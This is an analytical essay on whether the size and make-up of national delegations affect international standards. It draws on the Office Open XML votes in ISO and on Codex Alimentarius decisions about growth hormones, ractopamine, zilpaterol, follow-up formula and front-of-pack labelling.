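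| | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| P-members: yes, no, abstain | 17, 15, 9 | 24, 8, 9 |
| P-member votes in favour (at least 66.7%) | 53% | 75% |
| All votes: yes, no | 51, 18 | 61, 10 |
| All votes against (at most 25%) | 26% | 14% |
| P-member votes in favour without the 11 newcomers | 36% (8 of 22) | 73% (16 of 22) |

The recount in the last row shows that the new P-members did not decide either ballot. Without them, the draft would still have failed in 2007 and passed in 2008, though their votes made the 2007 defeat look much narrower. The seven countries that switched from no to yes mattered more. If any three of them had kept their original votes, the draft would have had 21 of 32 P-member votes, or 65.6%, and would have failed.

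The reasons countries changed their votes are harder to establish. ISO attributed the changes to the revisions agreed in Geneva, which is plausible for countries that had voted no with technical comments. In Norway, however, most members of the mirror committee wanted to keep the no vote, but the management of Standards Norway changed it to yes. The committee's chairman asked ISO to suspend the vote pending a government investigation, according to eWeek's *Questions Swirl Around Open XML Approval*. The draft would still have passed if Norway had voted no. Belgium's national body, also faced with a divided committee, abstained.

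In Britain, a group of Unix users asked the High Court to review BSI's decision to change its vote to yes. The judge refused, finding no arguable breach of BSI's procedures.

After the vote, the newcomers caused a different problem in SC 34, the JTC 1 subcommittee for document formats, where membership had also grown. A ballot there counted only if half the P-members voted. Bryan (2007), convenor of one of its working groups, wrote in *Report on WG1 activity for December 2007 Meeting* that half of all members and about two-thirds of new ones were not voting. Ballots on unrelated standards had failed, and the group had to repeat them.

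Updegrove blamed the countries that had upgraded just before the 2007 ballot. In *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due* he counted eight of these eleven countries as not having voted on a later proposal, and seven of those eight had voted yes to Office Open XML. Rick Jelliffe, a specialist who attended the Geneva meeting for Australia, replied in the comments that countries that had joined earlier were no better. He found eleven of them that had never voted on another draft, and they had split evenly over Office Open XML. He thought the trouble came from members on either side who were interested only in the two rival formats.

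The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. According to Mackie (2008), in *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals*, they questioned, among other things, whether members had seen the final revisions before voting, or had been given enough time to do so. The chief executives of ISO and IEC put the appeals to their technical management boards, whose members could vote to drop each appeal or send it to a conciliation panel. They advised against taking the appeals further, saying that the project had followed the JTC 1 rules and that national bodies were responsible for their own votes. The ballot paper, published by Groklaw (2008), set a deadline of 4 August.

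None of the appeals against OOXML won the two-thirds support from board members needed to continue, according to the official statement reprinted in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). ISO and IEC published the standard that November. Internet News' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* (2008) reported that six national members responded by questioning ISO's relevance. Microsoft called the approval "proof that the consensus-building process worked".

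The current Directives would prevent part of this sequence. If a text submitted for adoption fails its enquiry ballot, the adoption process ends. The text can then continue only through ordinary development, and only if the submitter chose that option at the start. A P-member that fails to vote on an important ballot is reminded and may be demoted to O-member, just like one that stops taking part. But a national body may still change its status at any time, including shortly before a ballot.

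### What would count as proof

Few committees have been scrutinized as closely as those that voted on Office Open XML, but attendance records alone cannot show that different delegates would have produced a different standard. Three questions help in judging the evidence from other fields.

A study of how delegates affect a standard needs a recorded difference in who took part, either between countries or over time. It should count the people who drafted and commented as well as those who attended, because many registered experts can be inactive, as India's list of AI experts showed. The Swedish working group's composition clearly varied, since its membership more than tripled in two weeks.

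Showing that the choice of delegates changed a standard's text requires evidence that links the two, such as a comparison of successive drafts with the comments each delegation submitted. The Office Open XML case shows that a committee's membership can change a national vote, but it is weaker evidence of changes to the text than its reputation suggests. The text changed between ballots in response to thousands of comments, but the vote counts do not show which changes depended on who sat in a particular national mirror committee.

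National interest alone could explain why countries with larger delegations win more often. A country that exports a lot of fish will probably send more people to a fish committee, but the same interest would also make it argue harder, prepare better and bargain more willingly. To separate the effect of the delegation from the effect of the interest, a researcher needs a case in which the delegation changes and the interest does not, such as when a travel budget is cut for unrelated reasons or a meeting moves to a country that can then send more officials cheaply. Sweden offers an unusually clean example, because its committee's majority reversed within two weeks, and its national interest in document formats can hardly have reversed that quickly.

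Büthe and Mattli's comparison of finance with product standards accounts for economic size but only partly for national interest, because a country may care more about one field than the other. Similarly, finding that countries with large delegations to Codex and ICAO got favourable texts would establish only an association. Showing that sending different delegates would have changed the wording would require a comparison that holds national interest constant.

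## Do countries that send more people get more of what they want?

Codex is the best place to look for an answer because its meeting reports list who took part. These lists show how many people a country sent, but not what it gained by sending them. Codex usually decides by consensus, and it tells delegates that its reports do not normally link views to particular delegations. The winners and losers are therefore on record mainly for the few decisions put to a vote.

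### Fifty years of delegate lists

Sebastian Klotz, then a doctoral candidate at the World Trade Institute in Bern, went through these lists by hand for *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius* (Klotz, 2018). He collected 871 reports from 43 committees, covering 1963 to 2015, and counted the delegates of 196 states, 327 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and 56 intergovernmental organisations. He split the period at 1995, when the WTO agreement on food safety gave Codex standards weight in trade disputes, because he expected governments to take more interest in Codex after that.

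| Yearly average | Before 1995 | After 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| States taking part | 74 | 144 |
| State delegates | 974 | 2,449 |
| States at sessions of the Commission | 56 | 121 |
| NGOs taking part | 37 | 76 |
| NGO delegates | 103 | 366 |

Participating states each sent about 13 delegates a year on average before 1995 and 17 after. About three-fifths of the growth in delegates therefore came from more countries taking part, and the rest from countries sending more people or going to more meetings.

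The WTO may have caused some of this, but a comparison of two averages cannot show how much. Attendance was already rising during the trade negotiations that began in 1986. The number of meetings also changed. Pereira notes in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, a legal study of Codex, that the Commission met only every second year from the early 1970s until 2003, when it returned to annual sessions. More sessions mean more delegates to count, even if delegations stay the same size.

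Klotz also found that the gap between the largest and smallest delegations had grown considerably, especially after 1995. The United States was by far the most central state in the network, based on how many committees each country takes part in. The other nine in the top ten, also rich countries, were the Netherlands, Australia, France, Switzerland, Canada, Germany, Great Britain, Sweden and Denmark. The network did not become more concentrated over time, though Klotz suspects his measure missed a change because it counts attendance and not the number of delegates.

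He describes the paper as a preliminary, descriptive analysis. It records when committees adopted, revised or amended 358 texts but does not test whether larger delegations changed the content of those texts.

### The advantage of hosting

Klotz's averages for individual committees measure delegation size, which may not reflect influence. Canada sent an average of 14 delegates to meetings on food labelling, the United States 12 to food hygiene and Germany nine to nutrition. Klotz writes that Germany "appears to have the most influence" on the nutrition committee because of its nine delegates.

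All three countries host the committee in question. In 2011 the labelling committee met in Quebec City, the nutrition committee in Bad Soden and the hygiene committee in Miami, according to an FAO meeting calendar. Host-country officials can attend at little cost, so a government may send people it would not send on a long-haul flight. The German figure is therefore weak evidence that Germany cares more about nutrition standards than other countries do, and weaker evidence that it gets the standards it wants.

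Hosting does not explain the American lead, however. The United States sent an average of ten people to the labelling committee in Canada, more than Germany sent to the committee it hosts. It also sent 14 to the Commission, which meets in Rome or Geneva.

The host government has another advantage, which is that it provides the committee's chair and secretariat, who can help shape the text. A delegate count misses this. In 1995, after receiving late comments on its draft standards for sugars and honey, the Codex Alimentarius Commission left the host's secretariat to revise the drafts further by correspondence. A chair should be neutral, but a country that supplies both the chair and the largest delegation has two possible sources of influence, and a delegate count cannot separate their effects.

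A change of host could help show whether larger delegations get more of what they want. The Netherlands, second on Klotz's list, hosted the committees on food additives and pesticide residues until China took them over in the mid-2000s. Klotz's data cover both periods, so a researcher could check whether the Dutch delegations shrank and the Chinese ones grew, then compare each country's success before and after the move. The Dutch results would be more informative, because China's food trade was changing quickly in those years and its interests would have changed too.

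### Who stays away

An FAO project report on developing countries' participation gives attendance figures for 2000 to 2008. Between 57 and 101 developing members came to each session of the Commission, where countries adopt standards, compared with 29 to 36 industrialised members. The pattern was different in the committees and working groups that prepare the texts, as the table shows. Each figure is the share of all developing or all industrialised members that attended.

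| Meeting | Industrialised members | Developing members |
|---|---|---|
| Committees on general subjects, such as labelling | 60–70% | 17% in 2000–2003, 25–27% in 2006–2008 |
| Committees on milk products and meat hygiene | 50–65% | generally under 15% |
| Working groups that met separately, 2008 | 30–45% | under 10% |

Developing countries were thus best represented at the final vote and worst represented during drafting. Pereira observes that very little remains to discuss by the time the Commission is due to adopt a standard. A country that attends only the Commission can usually support or oppose a text but has little chance to rewrite it.

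Money is one reason countries don't attend. Between May 2011 and July 2012, FAO's calendar included meetings in Quebec City, Cairns, Bad Soden, Miami and Rome. Attending these five meant 26 days of sessions on three continents. Each delegate also needed flights, hotels and sometimes visas, and time to read working papers that normally appear two months in advance. A ministry with two food scientists has only one left at home when the other travels.

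FAO also found problems that travel grants would not solve. Documents arrived late in countries where English is not an official language. Experienced officials left, and some governments rotated the people they sent, so each new delegate had to learn the procedures. Many countries lacked laboratories to produce data that supported their positions. Some complained that committees ignored written comments from absent countries. FAO was cautious about this complaint because some of these countries may simply have lost the argument.

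A small delegation can still put a subject on the agenda. Paraguay started the additives committee's work on the sweetener stevioside, and Ghana started a revision of the guidelines on supplementary foods for older infants and young children. Large countries do not always win. In June 2025 the contaminants committee sent forward a proposed limit for lead in spices even though India and China wanted higher limits, according to Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025). These are single cases, and nobody has counted how often small delegations succeed or large ones fail.

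### The vote on growth hormones, 1995

In 1995 the Commission considered maximum residue limits for five growth hormones used in cattle. A residue limit is the highest concentration of a drug that may remain in food. The United States and Canada exported beef from treated cattle, which the European Community banned. The WTO agreement had just come into force, so a Codex limit would help exporters challenge the ban.

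Spain, speaking for the EU, asked the Commission to adjourn the debate until after a scientific conference planned for later that year. The Commission took a roll-call vote, so its report lists how each country voted. The motion failed by 31 votes to 28, with five abstentions. All 14 EU members that voted supported adjournment, as did Norway, Switzerland, Russia, India and others. The United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, China and Brazil were among those voting against.

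The United States then asked for a secret ballot on the limits themselves, and a majority agreed. The Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The European Community's observer objected to the secrecy and warned that the Community might rethink its part in Codex. Several EU governments immediately distanced themselves from that warning.

The named vote is a rough test of whether countries with higher attendance get more of what they want. Of the ten countries that Klotz found most central, seven voted to adjourn and lost, while the United States, Australia and Canada won. Klotz's ranking covers five decades rather than this meeting alone, but the comparison gives no sign that the most active countries could win a contested vote.

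Thirteen African countries took part in the roll call, and their votes decided the outcome. Seven voted against adjournment, two voted for it and four abstained. Without their votes, the motion to adjourn would have passed by 26 to 24. None of these countries is in Klotz's top ten.

Later in the same session, Spain proposed another adjournment, this time on limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. Unlike the first, this motion passed, by 33 votes to 31 with six abstentions. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had moved to the side of adjournment since the first roll call, while Iraq, Kenya and the United Kingdom had moved the other way. Cameroon, Guinea, Lithuania and Luxembourg, which had not voted in the first roll call, all supported adjournment. Without their votes, the motion would have failed by 29 to 31.

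The somatotropin limits were still on hold 17 years later, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). Later sessions could have adopted them, so the four newcomers do not explain the whole delay. But their presence decided the vote that began the delay, and each needed to send only one delegate.

The hormone limits did matter in the trade dispute that followed. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the European ban was not based on a proper risk assessment. It rejected the lower panels' view that Codex standards were in effect binding. But Pereira argues that the scientific justification the Appellate Body demanded makes a stricter national rule almost impossible to defend.

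### Ractopamine, 2011 and 2012

Ractopamine is a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow more muscle and less fat. US farmers use it, and the EU and China ban it. JECFA, a committee of independent scientists that advises Codex on behalf of FAO and WHO, assessed the drug several times and found the proposed limits safe. The European Food Safety Authority criticised the data behind that assessment in 2009. China submitted its own studies of residues in pig organs, including lungs, which many Chinese people eat. Few developing countries could have produced such studies.

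The Commission failed to agree in 2010. Its chair then asked an informal group of 11 members, including the United States, the EU, China and Ghana, to look for a compromise, but they also failed. At the 2011 session the United States called for a vote. Codex rules allow a vote only after every effort to reach consensus, so the Commission first had to decide whether to hold one. According to the extract from the session report published by the University of Reading (2011), the EU cast 27 votes on this question, and the secretariat checked twice that all 27 member states were present. *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) reports that the Commission decided against voting on the limits by 68 to 59, with nine abstentions.

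A year later, Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. This time the Commission agreed, by 68 to 64, to hold a vote. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports that the Commission then adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. If one country had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied and the limits would have failed.

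The ballot was secret, but many countries had made their positions public. The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012) named the United States, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines as supporters. The Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012) listed the EU and other European countries, China, India, Russia and many African and Asian countries among the opponents. If all EU members were again present, the EU cast 27 of the 67 votes against, or about 40%.

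The United States sent 24 people to the 2012 session, eight of them advisers from outside government. The 144 member countries and 36 observer organisations sent 580 people in all, an average of just over three each. The American delegation had one vote, the same as a one-person delegation. Its size may still have helped, since 24 people can talk to far more undecided delegations than one person can. No published record shows whether they changed any votes.

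The United States had also lost the vote on the same procedural question a year earlier, when it already had strong reasons to bring a large team. Between the two sessions, votes in favour of proceeding rose by nine and votes against fell by four. Because both ballots were secret, outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from countries changing their minds and how much from different countries attending.

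Secret ballots also make it harder for a government to monitor its delegate. A ministry can check a roll call to see whether its delegate followed instructions, but after a secret ballot it has only the delegate's word. Choosing a reliable delegate therefore matters more when the vote is secret, and lobbying in the corridors is harder for anyone at home to detect.

### What one vote per state did for small countries

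China's delegation told the Commission in 2011 that China and the EU together accounted for 70% of the world's pork production. Both opposed the limits and lost the vote a year later. Each state had one vote, so China, the largest producer, had the same voting power as Costa Rica, and small countries had a real say over a rule that mattered most to a few very large ones.

Sending more people did not give countries much say over the content of the rules. In the hormone and ractopamine cases, delegates could accept or reject numbers, and in the ractopamine case those numbers came from JECFA. Pereira considers the scientific stage the critical one, because member countries are not represented there and its results heavily influence everything that follows. The United States also could not write its own limits into Codex. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* reported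 a Codex limit of 10 parts per billion for muscle meat, while the US regulator allowed 30 in beef and 50 in pork.

The pattern continued with zilpaterol, another drug that makes cattle gain weight. In 2022 the EU, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia opposed the proposed limits, while the United States, Chile, Uruguay and Zimbabwe supported them (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts outbreak guidelines; other standards debated*, 2023). The Commission moved the draft forward that year but refused to change its rules to allow immediate adoption (University of Reading, 2022). It adopted the limits in 2023 by a larger margin, 88 votes to 49 (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023).

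| Final vote on limits | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53.2% |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 7 | 50.7% |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64.2% |

All three would have failed under the two-thirds majority that Codex members once considered. The zilpaterol limits would have fallen four votes short. A two-thirds rule would have protected the EU and China in these cases and reduced the influence of the small exporting countries whose votes completed the majorities.

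The table also shows that many more countries now take part. Only 69 voted or abstained on the hormones in 1995, when the Commission was having trouble reaching a quorum, compared with 148 on zilpaterol. A few absent countries could have changed the first two results but not the third.

These votes are exceptional, so they offer limited evidence on whether countries that send more people get more of what they want. At the 2012 session, the Commission adopted more than 20 new standards and over 270 pesticide limits, and the ractopamine limits were the only ones that went to a vote in USDA's account. Even the American delegation, which had won, said that voting should be a rare exception. In conclusions reprinted by 3tres3 (2012), the EU's ministers regretted that a standard had passed by two votes. Burkard (2012) warned in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* that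 a drift towards majority voting could undermine the legitimacy of Codex.

Most decisions are made without a ballot, and delegation size could matter much more for those. A country with 14 delegates can follow several informal discussions at once and keep a specialist in the room for every item, while a country with one delegate has to choose which discussions to attend. The contested votes show that a large delegation does not guarantee success, but they cannot rule out an effect on ordinary drafting.

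### What the Codex Trust Fund paid for

The Commission raised the idea of a fund for developing countries in 1995, at the same session as the hormone vote. According to FAO, the organisers were still waiting in 2003 for the first US$500,000, the minimum they needed to invite applications. The FAO/WHO fund began work in 2004 and ran until 2015.

The Codex Trust Fund mainly paid for travel. It helped more than 2,300 people from developing countries and countries in economic transition take part in Codex work and trained more than 1,200, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*. That is about 190 participants a year. Klotz reports an average of 2,449 state delegates a year after 1995, so the fund paid for roughly one delegate in 13.

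The effect was larger for the poorest countries. FAO found that most West African countries sent two delegates to a meeting, one paid for by the government and the other by the fund, while Ghana often sent three to five. FAO thought that the countries that attended most regularly had capable Codex officials at home, and singled out the contact points in Ghana and Mali. FAO had no comparison group, so it could not separate the benefits of the money from those of good administration.

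Attendance by developing countries in the committees on general subjects rose from 17% to more than 25% at about the time the fund started. FAO concluded that the fund seemed to have played a visible role. The timing is consistent with that, but interest in Codex was also growing for other reasons, and the figures do not separate funded delegates from other delegates.

The fund's rules could provide a better test, because countries "graduated", or lost their support, after a transitional period. If a country's attendance fell when it graduated, its attendance had depended on the money. If attendance held up, the government had come to value the meetings enough to pay for them. Latin American countries complained that the graduation rules put them at a disadvantage compared with other regions, which suggests that some expected to struggle without the money.

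WHO (2015) describes a final evaluation of the fund, which ran from June 2014 to February 2015 and was meant to guide decisions about its replacement. FAO and WHO then changed what the fund paid for. The second fund, launched in January 2016, paid for projects that countries applied for to strengthen their own Codex offices and committees. Codex Alimentarius told delegates that the new fund did not support attending meetings in person.

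FAO's earlier findings gave some support for this change. A delegate whose travel is funded but who has no national position, data or anyone to consult at home can add little to a meeting. But FAO had also warned that building institutions is hard to do well. It found that the lasting effect of its own training and support was often unknown and sometimes perhaps negligible, because institutions decayed when projects ended or governments changed.

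The second fund supported 43 projects involving 62 countries. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* credits these projects with greater participation by low- and middle-income countries, including more work proposals, better-prepared national positions and more data. It does not give before-and-after figures for those countries, so the claim is harder to check than the first fund's attendance rates.

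The fund depended entirely on donors, and by 2025 it was running out of money. It paused several projects and could not start new ones. That autumn the Codex Executive Committee discussed phasing out the fund and recommended that members consider other ways to help eligible countries, according to Codex Alimentarius' *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission*. One candidate was the Standards and Trade Development Facility, a partnership that helps developing countries meet food safety and animal and plant health standards. At a meeting recorded by STDF (2026), FAO said that the facility could not replace the fund, whose specific purpose was to strengthen national Codex institutions.

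In July 2026 FAO announced that it was increasing its own investment in Codex, but the need remains. Of the 131 countries that replied to a 2023 survey of Codex members, 82 had low or middle incomes, and these countries reported lacking the resources and capacity to use Codex texts effectively, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Codex Members Express Satisfaction With Codex Texts, Barriers to Implementation* (2024).

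### Remote meetings, and the missing figures for ISO

Remote meetings can also cut the cost of attendance. Codex held its first virtual meetings in 2020 because of the pandemic. Delegates no longer needed flights or visas, so a poor country could in principle send as many people as a rich one.

The savings came with problems. Delegates in different time zones had to read the draft report and respond to it during a single online session. Adopting the Commission's report, the last step of each session, overran in 2022 for the second year in a row, according to Food Compliance International's *New food safety standards* (2022). In December 2023 the Commission went back to adopting its report in person (University of Reading, 2023). For the July 2026 session in Geneva, Codex planned a webcast of the plenary in all six UN languages, according to WebWire's *Forty-ninth session of the FAO/WHO Codex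 Alimentarius Commission adopts new standards* (2026). A webcast lets officials at home follow the debate and advise their delegate, but it does not let them speak.

Whether remote meetings brought in more small countries remains an open question. Klotz's data stop in 2015. Extending them to cover 2020 to 2022 would be useful, because travel costs fell for every country at once, for reasons unrelated to any particular standard. If small delegations grew during those years, cost had been holding them back. Otherwise, staff time and expertise are the more likely obstacles, and cheaper travel would achieve little. Comparing the texts adopted in those years with earlier ones would then be a fairer test of whether broader participation leads to different standards.

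ISO publishes the P-members of each committee but not attendance lists, so researchers cannot repeat Klotz's count there. Membership is a poor substitute for attendance data, since many new members of SC 34 failed to vote and many of India's registered AI experts did not answer their own national body. Comparing developing and industrialised countries in ISO would require each national body to release its records of who registered, attended and sent comments.

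## What happens when company staff sit in a national delegation?

The best evidence of how often governments bring company staff as advisers comes from the Codex committees on nutrition and food labelling. Both recently worked on texts that could reduce food companies' sales. In 2023, the nutrition committee finished revising its 1987 standard for follow-up formula, the milk products sold for children aged six months to three years. New Zealand had proposed the revision in 2010. The labelling committee began work in 2016 on guidelines for front-of-pack labels, which present nutrition information in simplified forms such as traffic lights, star ratings or sugar warnings.

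### How many delegates work for companies

The nutrition committee met 11 times between 2009 and 2019, and 37 Codex members attended at least nine of the sessions. Thirty of the 37 (81%) had people from companies or business associations in their delegations. The exceptions were Belgium, Finland, Singapore, South Africa, Sweden, Zimbabwe and the EU's own delegation.

The 81% figure includes every country that brought at least one such person. On average, the private sector made up 73% of the French delegation, 68% of the German, 64% of the Colombian and 59% of the Swiss. The French and German figures matter less than they seem, because the EU often speaks for its member states, and its own delegation had no company staff.

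A more detailed count of delegates at the nutrition committee's five sessions from 2015 to 2019 groups them by the employer shown in the list of participants. *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) uses similar groups for the labelling committee's five sessions between 2016 and 2023.

| Average share of national delegates | Nutrition committee, 2015–2019 | Labelling committee, 2016–2023 |
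|---|---|---|
| Ministries other than health | 37.2% | 59.8% |
| Food industry | 28.5% | 16.1% |
| Health ministries | 21.9% | 13.5% |
| Others, such as academics | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Civil society groups | 1.1% | 0.9% |

An average session of the nutrition committee had 63 delegates from industry and two or three from civil society groups. A few delegations, including at least four to the nutrition committee, consisted entirely of company staff. Boatwright and colleagues found that Costa Rica, Malaysia and Mozambique had only industry representatives at some point. Costa Rica and New Zealand co-chaired the working group that drafted the labelling guidelines.

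One company can have staff in many delegations, which lets it follow, and try to shape, many national positions. At the labelling sessions, Abbott had people in the delegations of 17 countries, Coca-Cola in 16 and Nestlé in ten.

Business associations also make up most of the observers. They were 40 of the 67 observer organisations (about 60%) at the nutrition committee between 2009 and 2019. For the labelling committee, Boatwright and colleagues report industry's share of observers as 84.2% in their abstract but 63.1% in their results, where intergovernmental organisations make up 27.8% and civil society 9.1%. The lower figure is safer to use because it belongs to a breakdown that adds up to 100%.

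Participant lists do not always show a delegate's ties to industry. Vietnam's delegation to the 2019 nutrition session included 11 people with no organisation beside their names. An internet search identified five of them as industry staff, which brought the industry total to 12 of the delegation's 21 members. One Russian delegate represented a business union in 2016 and the government from 2017. In some years a Brazilian delegate was listed under the University of São Paulo, and in others attended for the International Life Sciences Institute, an observer organisation founded by a former Coca-Cola chief executive. The industry shares in the table are therefore probably too low.

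The share for ministries other than health is a poor measure of trade officials because Boatwright and colleagues included food and drug standards bodies in that group, and an official from such a body may work only on food safety. USDA (2017) listed nine government advisers and six from outside government in the US delegation to the 2017 nutrition session. For the 2024 labelling session, USDA reported five government advisers and seven from outside. These figures do not separate company staff from academics or consumer groups.

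### Do company advisers influence decisions?

In *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling*, Thow, Jones and colleagues (2019) put this question to 28 people who knew the process. The interviews ran from July 2017 to April 2018, while the labelling committee was discussing its guidelines. Nine interviewees worked for international bodies such as WHO, the WTO and the Codex secretariat, seven for public health and consumer groups, six for universities, and six for national Codex contact points.

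All the public health interviewees said industry strongly influenced Codex decisions. The contact point staff said the industry representatives in delegations did not. Neither group was neutral. Contact points help choose delegations, so agreeing would mean admitting their own failure, and many of the public health interviewees wanted stricter labels than they expected to get. The researchers also invited people from industry, but all of them declined or did not reply.

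One interviewee who campaigned for front-of-pack labels in her region said she was told to speak to health officials, while the companies opposing the labels spoke to trade and industry officials. Two other interviewees thought committees knew about the imbalance and tried to give more attention to comments from non-governmental observers.

### How a ban became a narrower rule

The hardest fight over follow-up formula was about cross-promotion, or advertising one product through a related one. Many manufacturers sell infant formula as number 1, a product for older infants as number 2 and one for toddlers as number 3, in similar packaging. Even where a country bans advertisements for infant formula, as WHO's 1981 marketing code recommends, an advertisement for number 3 can still promote number 1. Kenya and Tanzania told the committee that similar labels had led people to feed infants unsuitable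 products. WHO guidance in 2016 called for an end to cross-promotion.

In November 2018 the nutrition committee added a sentence to its draft prohibiting cross-promotion on the label. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Report of the Fortieth Session of the Codex Committee on Nutrition* (2018), some delegations objected that the rule might extend to advertising, which they considered outside the committee's mandate. The committee kept the sentence but left open whether it should refer to the "label" or to "labelling", which in Codex also covers material displayed near a food to promote its sale.

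The labelling committee, which reviews such provisions, discussed the sentence in 2019. Its members had varied views, according to *45th Session of the Codex Committee on Food Labelling* by India's food regulator, FSSAI. The committee sent the question back to the nutrition committee.

In November 2019 the nutrition committee dropped the sentence. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Report of the Forty-first Session of the Codex Committee on Nutrition* (2019), opponents said that Codex had no definition of cross-promotion and that countries would interpret the term differently. Supporters answered that WHO documents already defined it and that the definition could go in a footnote. Australia proposed other wording, and after a long discussion the committee agreed on a new section. It prohibits the labelling of formula for older infants from referring to infant formula, the toddler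 product or formula for special medical purposes, whether in numbers, text, statements or images.

The committee did not adopt a proposal to replace "refer" with "resemble". Manufacturers therefore cannot show a tin of infant formula on the number 2 product, but Russ, Baker and colleagues (2021) note in *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* that the rule does not explicitly stop the two products from looking alike. Supporters of the ban did get the broader word "labelling", as they had asked.

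In 2019, eleven countries that had supported the ban, including Burkina Faso, Kenya, Mali, Norway and Switzerland, accepted its removal. India also accepted the new text "in the spirit of compromise", according to FSSAI's *41st Session of the Codex Committee on Nutrition*. Some observers told the 2020 Commission that the draft still did too little about cross-promotion, according to an extract in *43rd Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2020) by Baby Milk Action, a British campaign group. Baby Milk Action (2023) still listed cross-promotion as an unresolved problem when the committee sent the finished standard to the Commission for adoption.

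### Did company staff cause the change?

Proving that company staff in a delegation changed a standard would again require a recorded difference in who took part, evidence linking that difference to the standard's wording, and a comparison that holds national interest constant.

The table shows a difference between delegations with and without company staff. It covers 41 delegations that took a clear side on labelling follow-up formula between 2015 and 2019. It excludes Nepal and Tanzania, which brought civil society members and argued for stricter rules, because the data don't clearly show whether they also brought company staff.

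| Position on labelling | Delegations with company staff | Delegations without company staff |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules, on health grounds | 6 | 12 |
| Looser rules, favouring trade | 15 | 8 |

Of the delegations with company staff, 71% wanted looser rules, compared with 40% of the others. Company staff may have influenced their delegations, but we would also expect this gap if governments with large food industries both opposed the ban and invited their companies along.

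The evidence that company staff influenced the wording is weak. Committee reports rarely say which country made an argument, and Russ and colleagues found that the working group's discussions were completely hidden from outsiders. The countries that changed sides also do not fit a simple account of company influence. Burkina Faso and Mali had only ministry officials in their delegations when they stopped supporting the ban in 2019, while Kenya had industry staff in its delegation when it criticised cross-promotion in 2017. Company staff may have helped to persuade other delegations during breaks, but no public record shows that they did.

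National interest is an even bigger problem for the claim that company staff influence a delegation's position. The United States, the EU, Australia and New Zealand are major exporters of formula and milk powder, so their governments had reason to oppose the ban with or without company staff in their delegations. The EU opposed it with no company staff in its delegation. Switzerland is the home of Nestlé, and most of its delegates came from the private sector, yet it argued for the ban before accepting the compromise.

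### Where company positions lost

The same committee, with much the same delegations, rejected several positions that industry favoured. The table compares the two sides on five disputes, using Russ and colleagues' classification of positions as public health or industry.

| Dispute | Public health position | Industry position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-promotion | Prohibit it | Leave it out of the standard | No reference to related products, but the term is gone |
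| Name of the toddler product | No "formula" or "formulated" | Allow "formulated" | Names such as "drink for young children" |
| Is the toddler product a breast-milk substitute? | Yes | No | No statement, but a footnote notes that some countries regulate it as one |
| Structure | One standard in two parts | Two standards | One standard in two parts |
| Sweet-tasting additives | Prohibit them | No explicit restriction | Ban on ingredients added to sweeten the product |

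Public health advocates won on the name, the structure and the additives, but got less than they wanted on the other two disputes, which probably matter more to sales. The count also depends on how Russ and colleagues classified positions, since a government that opposes a rule because it thinks the rule is unworkable can still be counted as siding with industry.

The dispute over sweetness shows how technical these arguments can be. Lactose, the sugar in milk, is the preferred carbohydrate in the toddler product, but a soy-based version needs a different one. In 2018 some members proposed a limit based on dextrose equivalent, a measure of certain sugars. Others objected that dextrose equivalent does not measure sweetness and that nobody could check it in the finished product. A year later, the committee was split between preferring carbohydrates that add no sweet taste and allowing any that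 are no sweeter than lactose.

The committee combined the two, so manufacturers should prefer carbohydrates that do not taste sweet and must never use one sweeter than lactose. It also banned ingredients added to create or enhance a sweet taste. The baby-food industry's international association, ISDI, had opposed explicit restrictions on sweet-tasting additives, as had Chile, Costa Rica and Russia. Enforcement may be difficult, because the committee still had to ask another Codex committee whether a validated way to measure sweetness existed. Baby Milk Action considered the new sugar limits an improvement, since the 1987 standard had none, but listed sweetness among the remaining problems.

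The United States recorded a reservation about the footnote on breast-milk substitutes, arguing that it described some countries' current practice and was not a conclusion reached by Codex. Campaigners valued the footnote because a government that restricts the marketing of toddler milk could cite it in a trade dispute.

Boatwright and colleagues report that 12 countries supported including warnings, such as "high in sugar", in the front-of-pack guidelines, while 14, counting the EU, did not. The committee did not settle whether the guidelines covered warnings. Codex did not name the countries on each side, so nobody can check whether those against warnings had more company staff in their delegations.

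The guidelines exempt infant formula, follow-up formula and foods for special medical purposes from front-of-pack labelling, which suited both sides. ISDI had argued that the labels would discriminate unfairly against special dietary foods. The International Baby Food Action Network, which campaigns for breastfeeding, wanted formula exempted because it feared that companies would use favourable labels as promotion.

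### Company staff or trade ministries?

Officials from ministries other than health outnumbered industry staff in labelling delegations by almost four to one. Many delegations would therefore consist mainly of officials with priorities other than health even without company advisers. Interviewees told Thow and colleagues that countries often place their Codex contact point in a ministry of agriculture, industry or commerce, and rarely in the health ministry.

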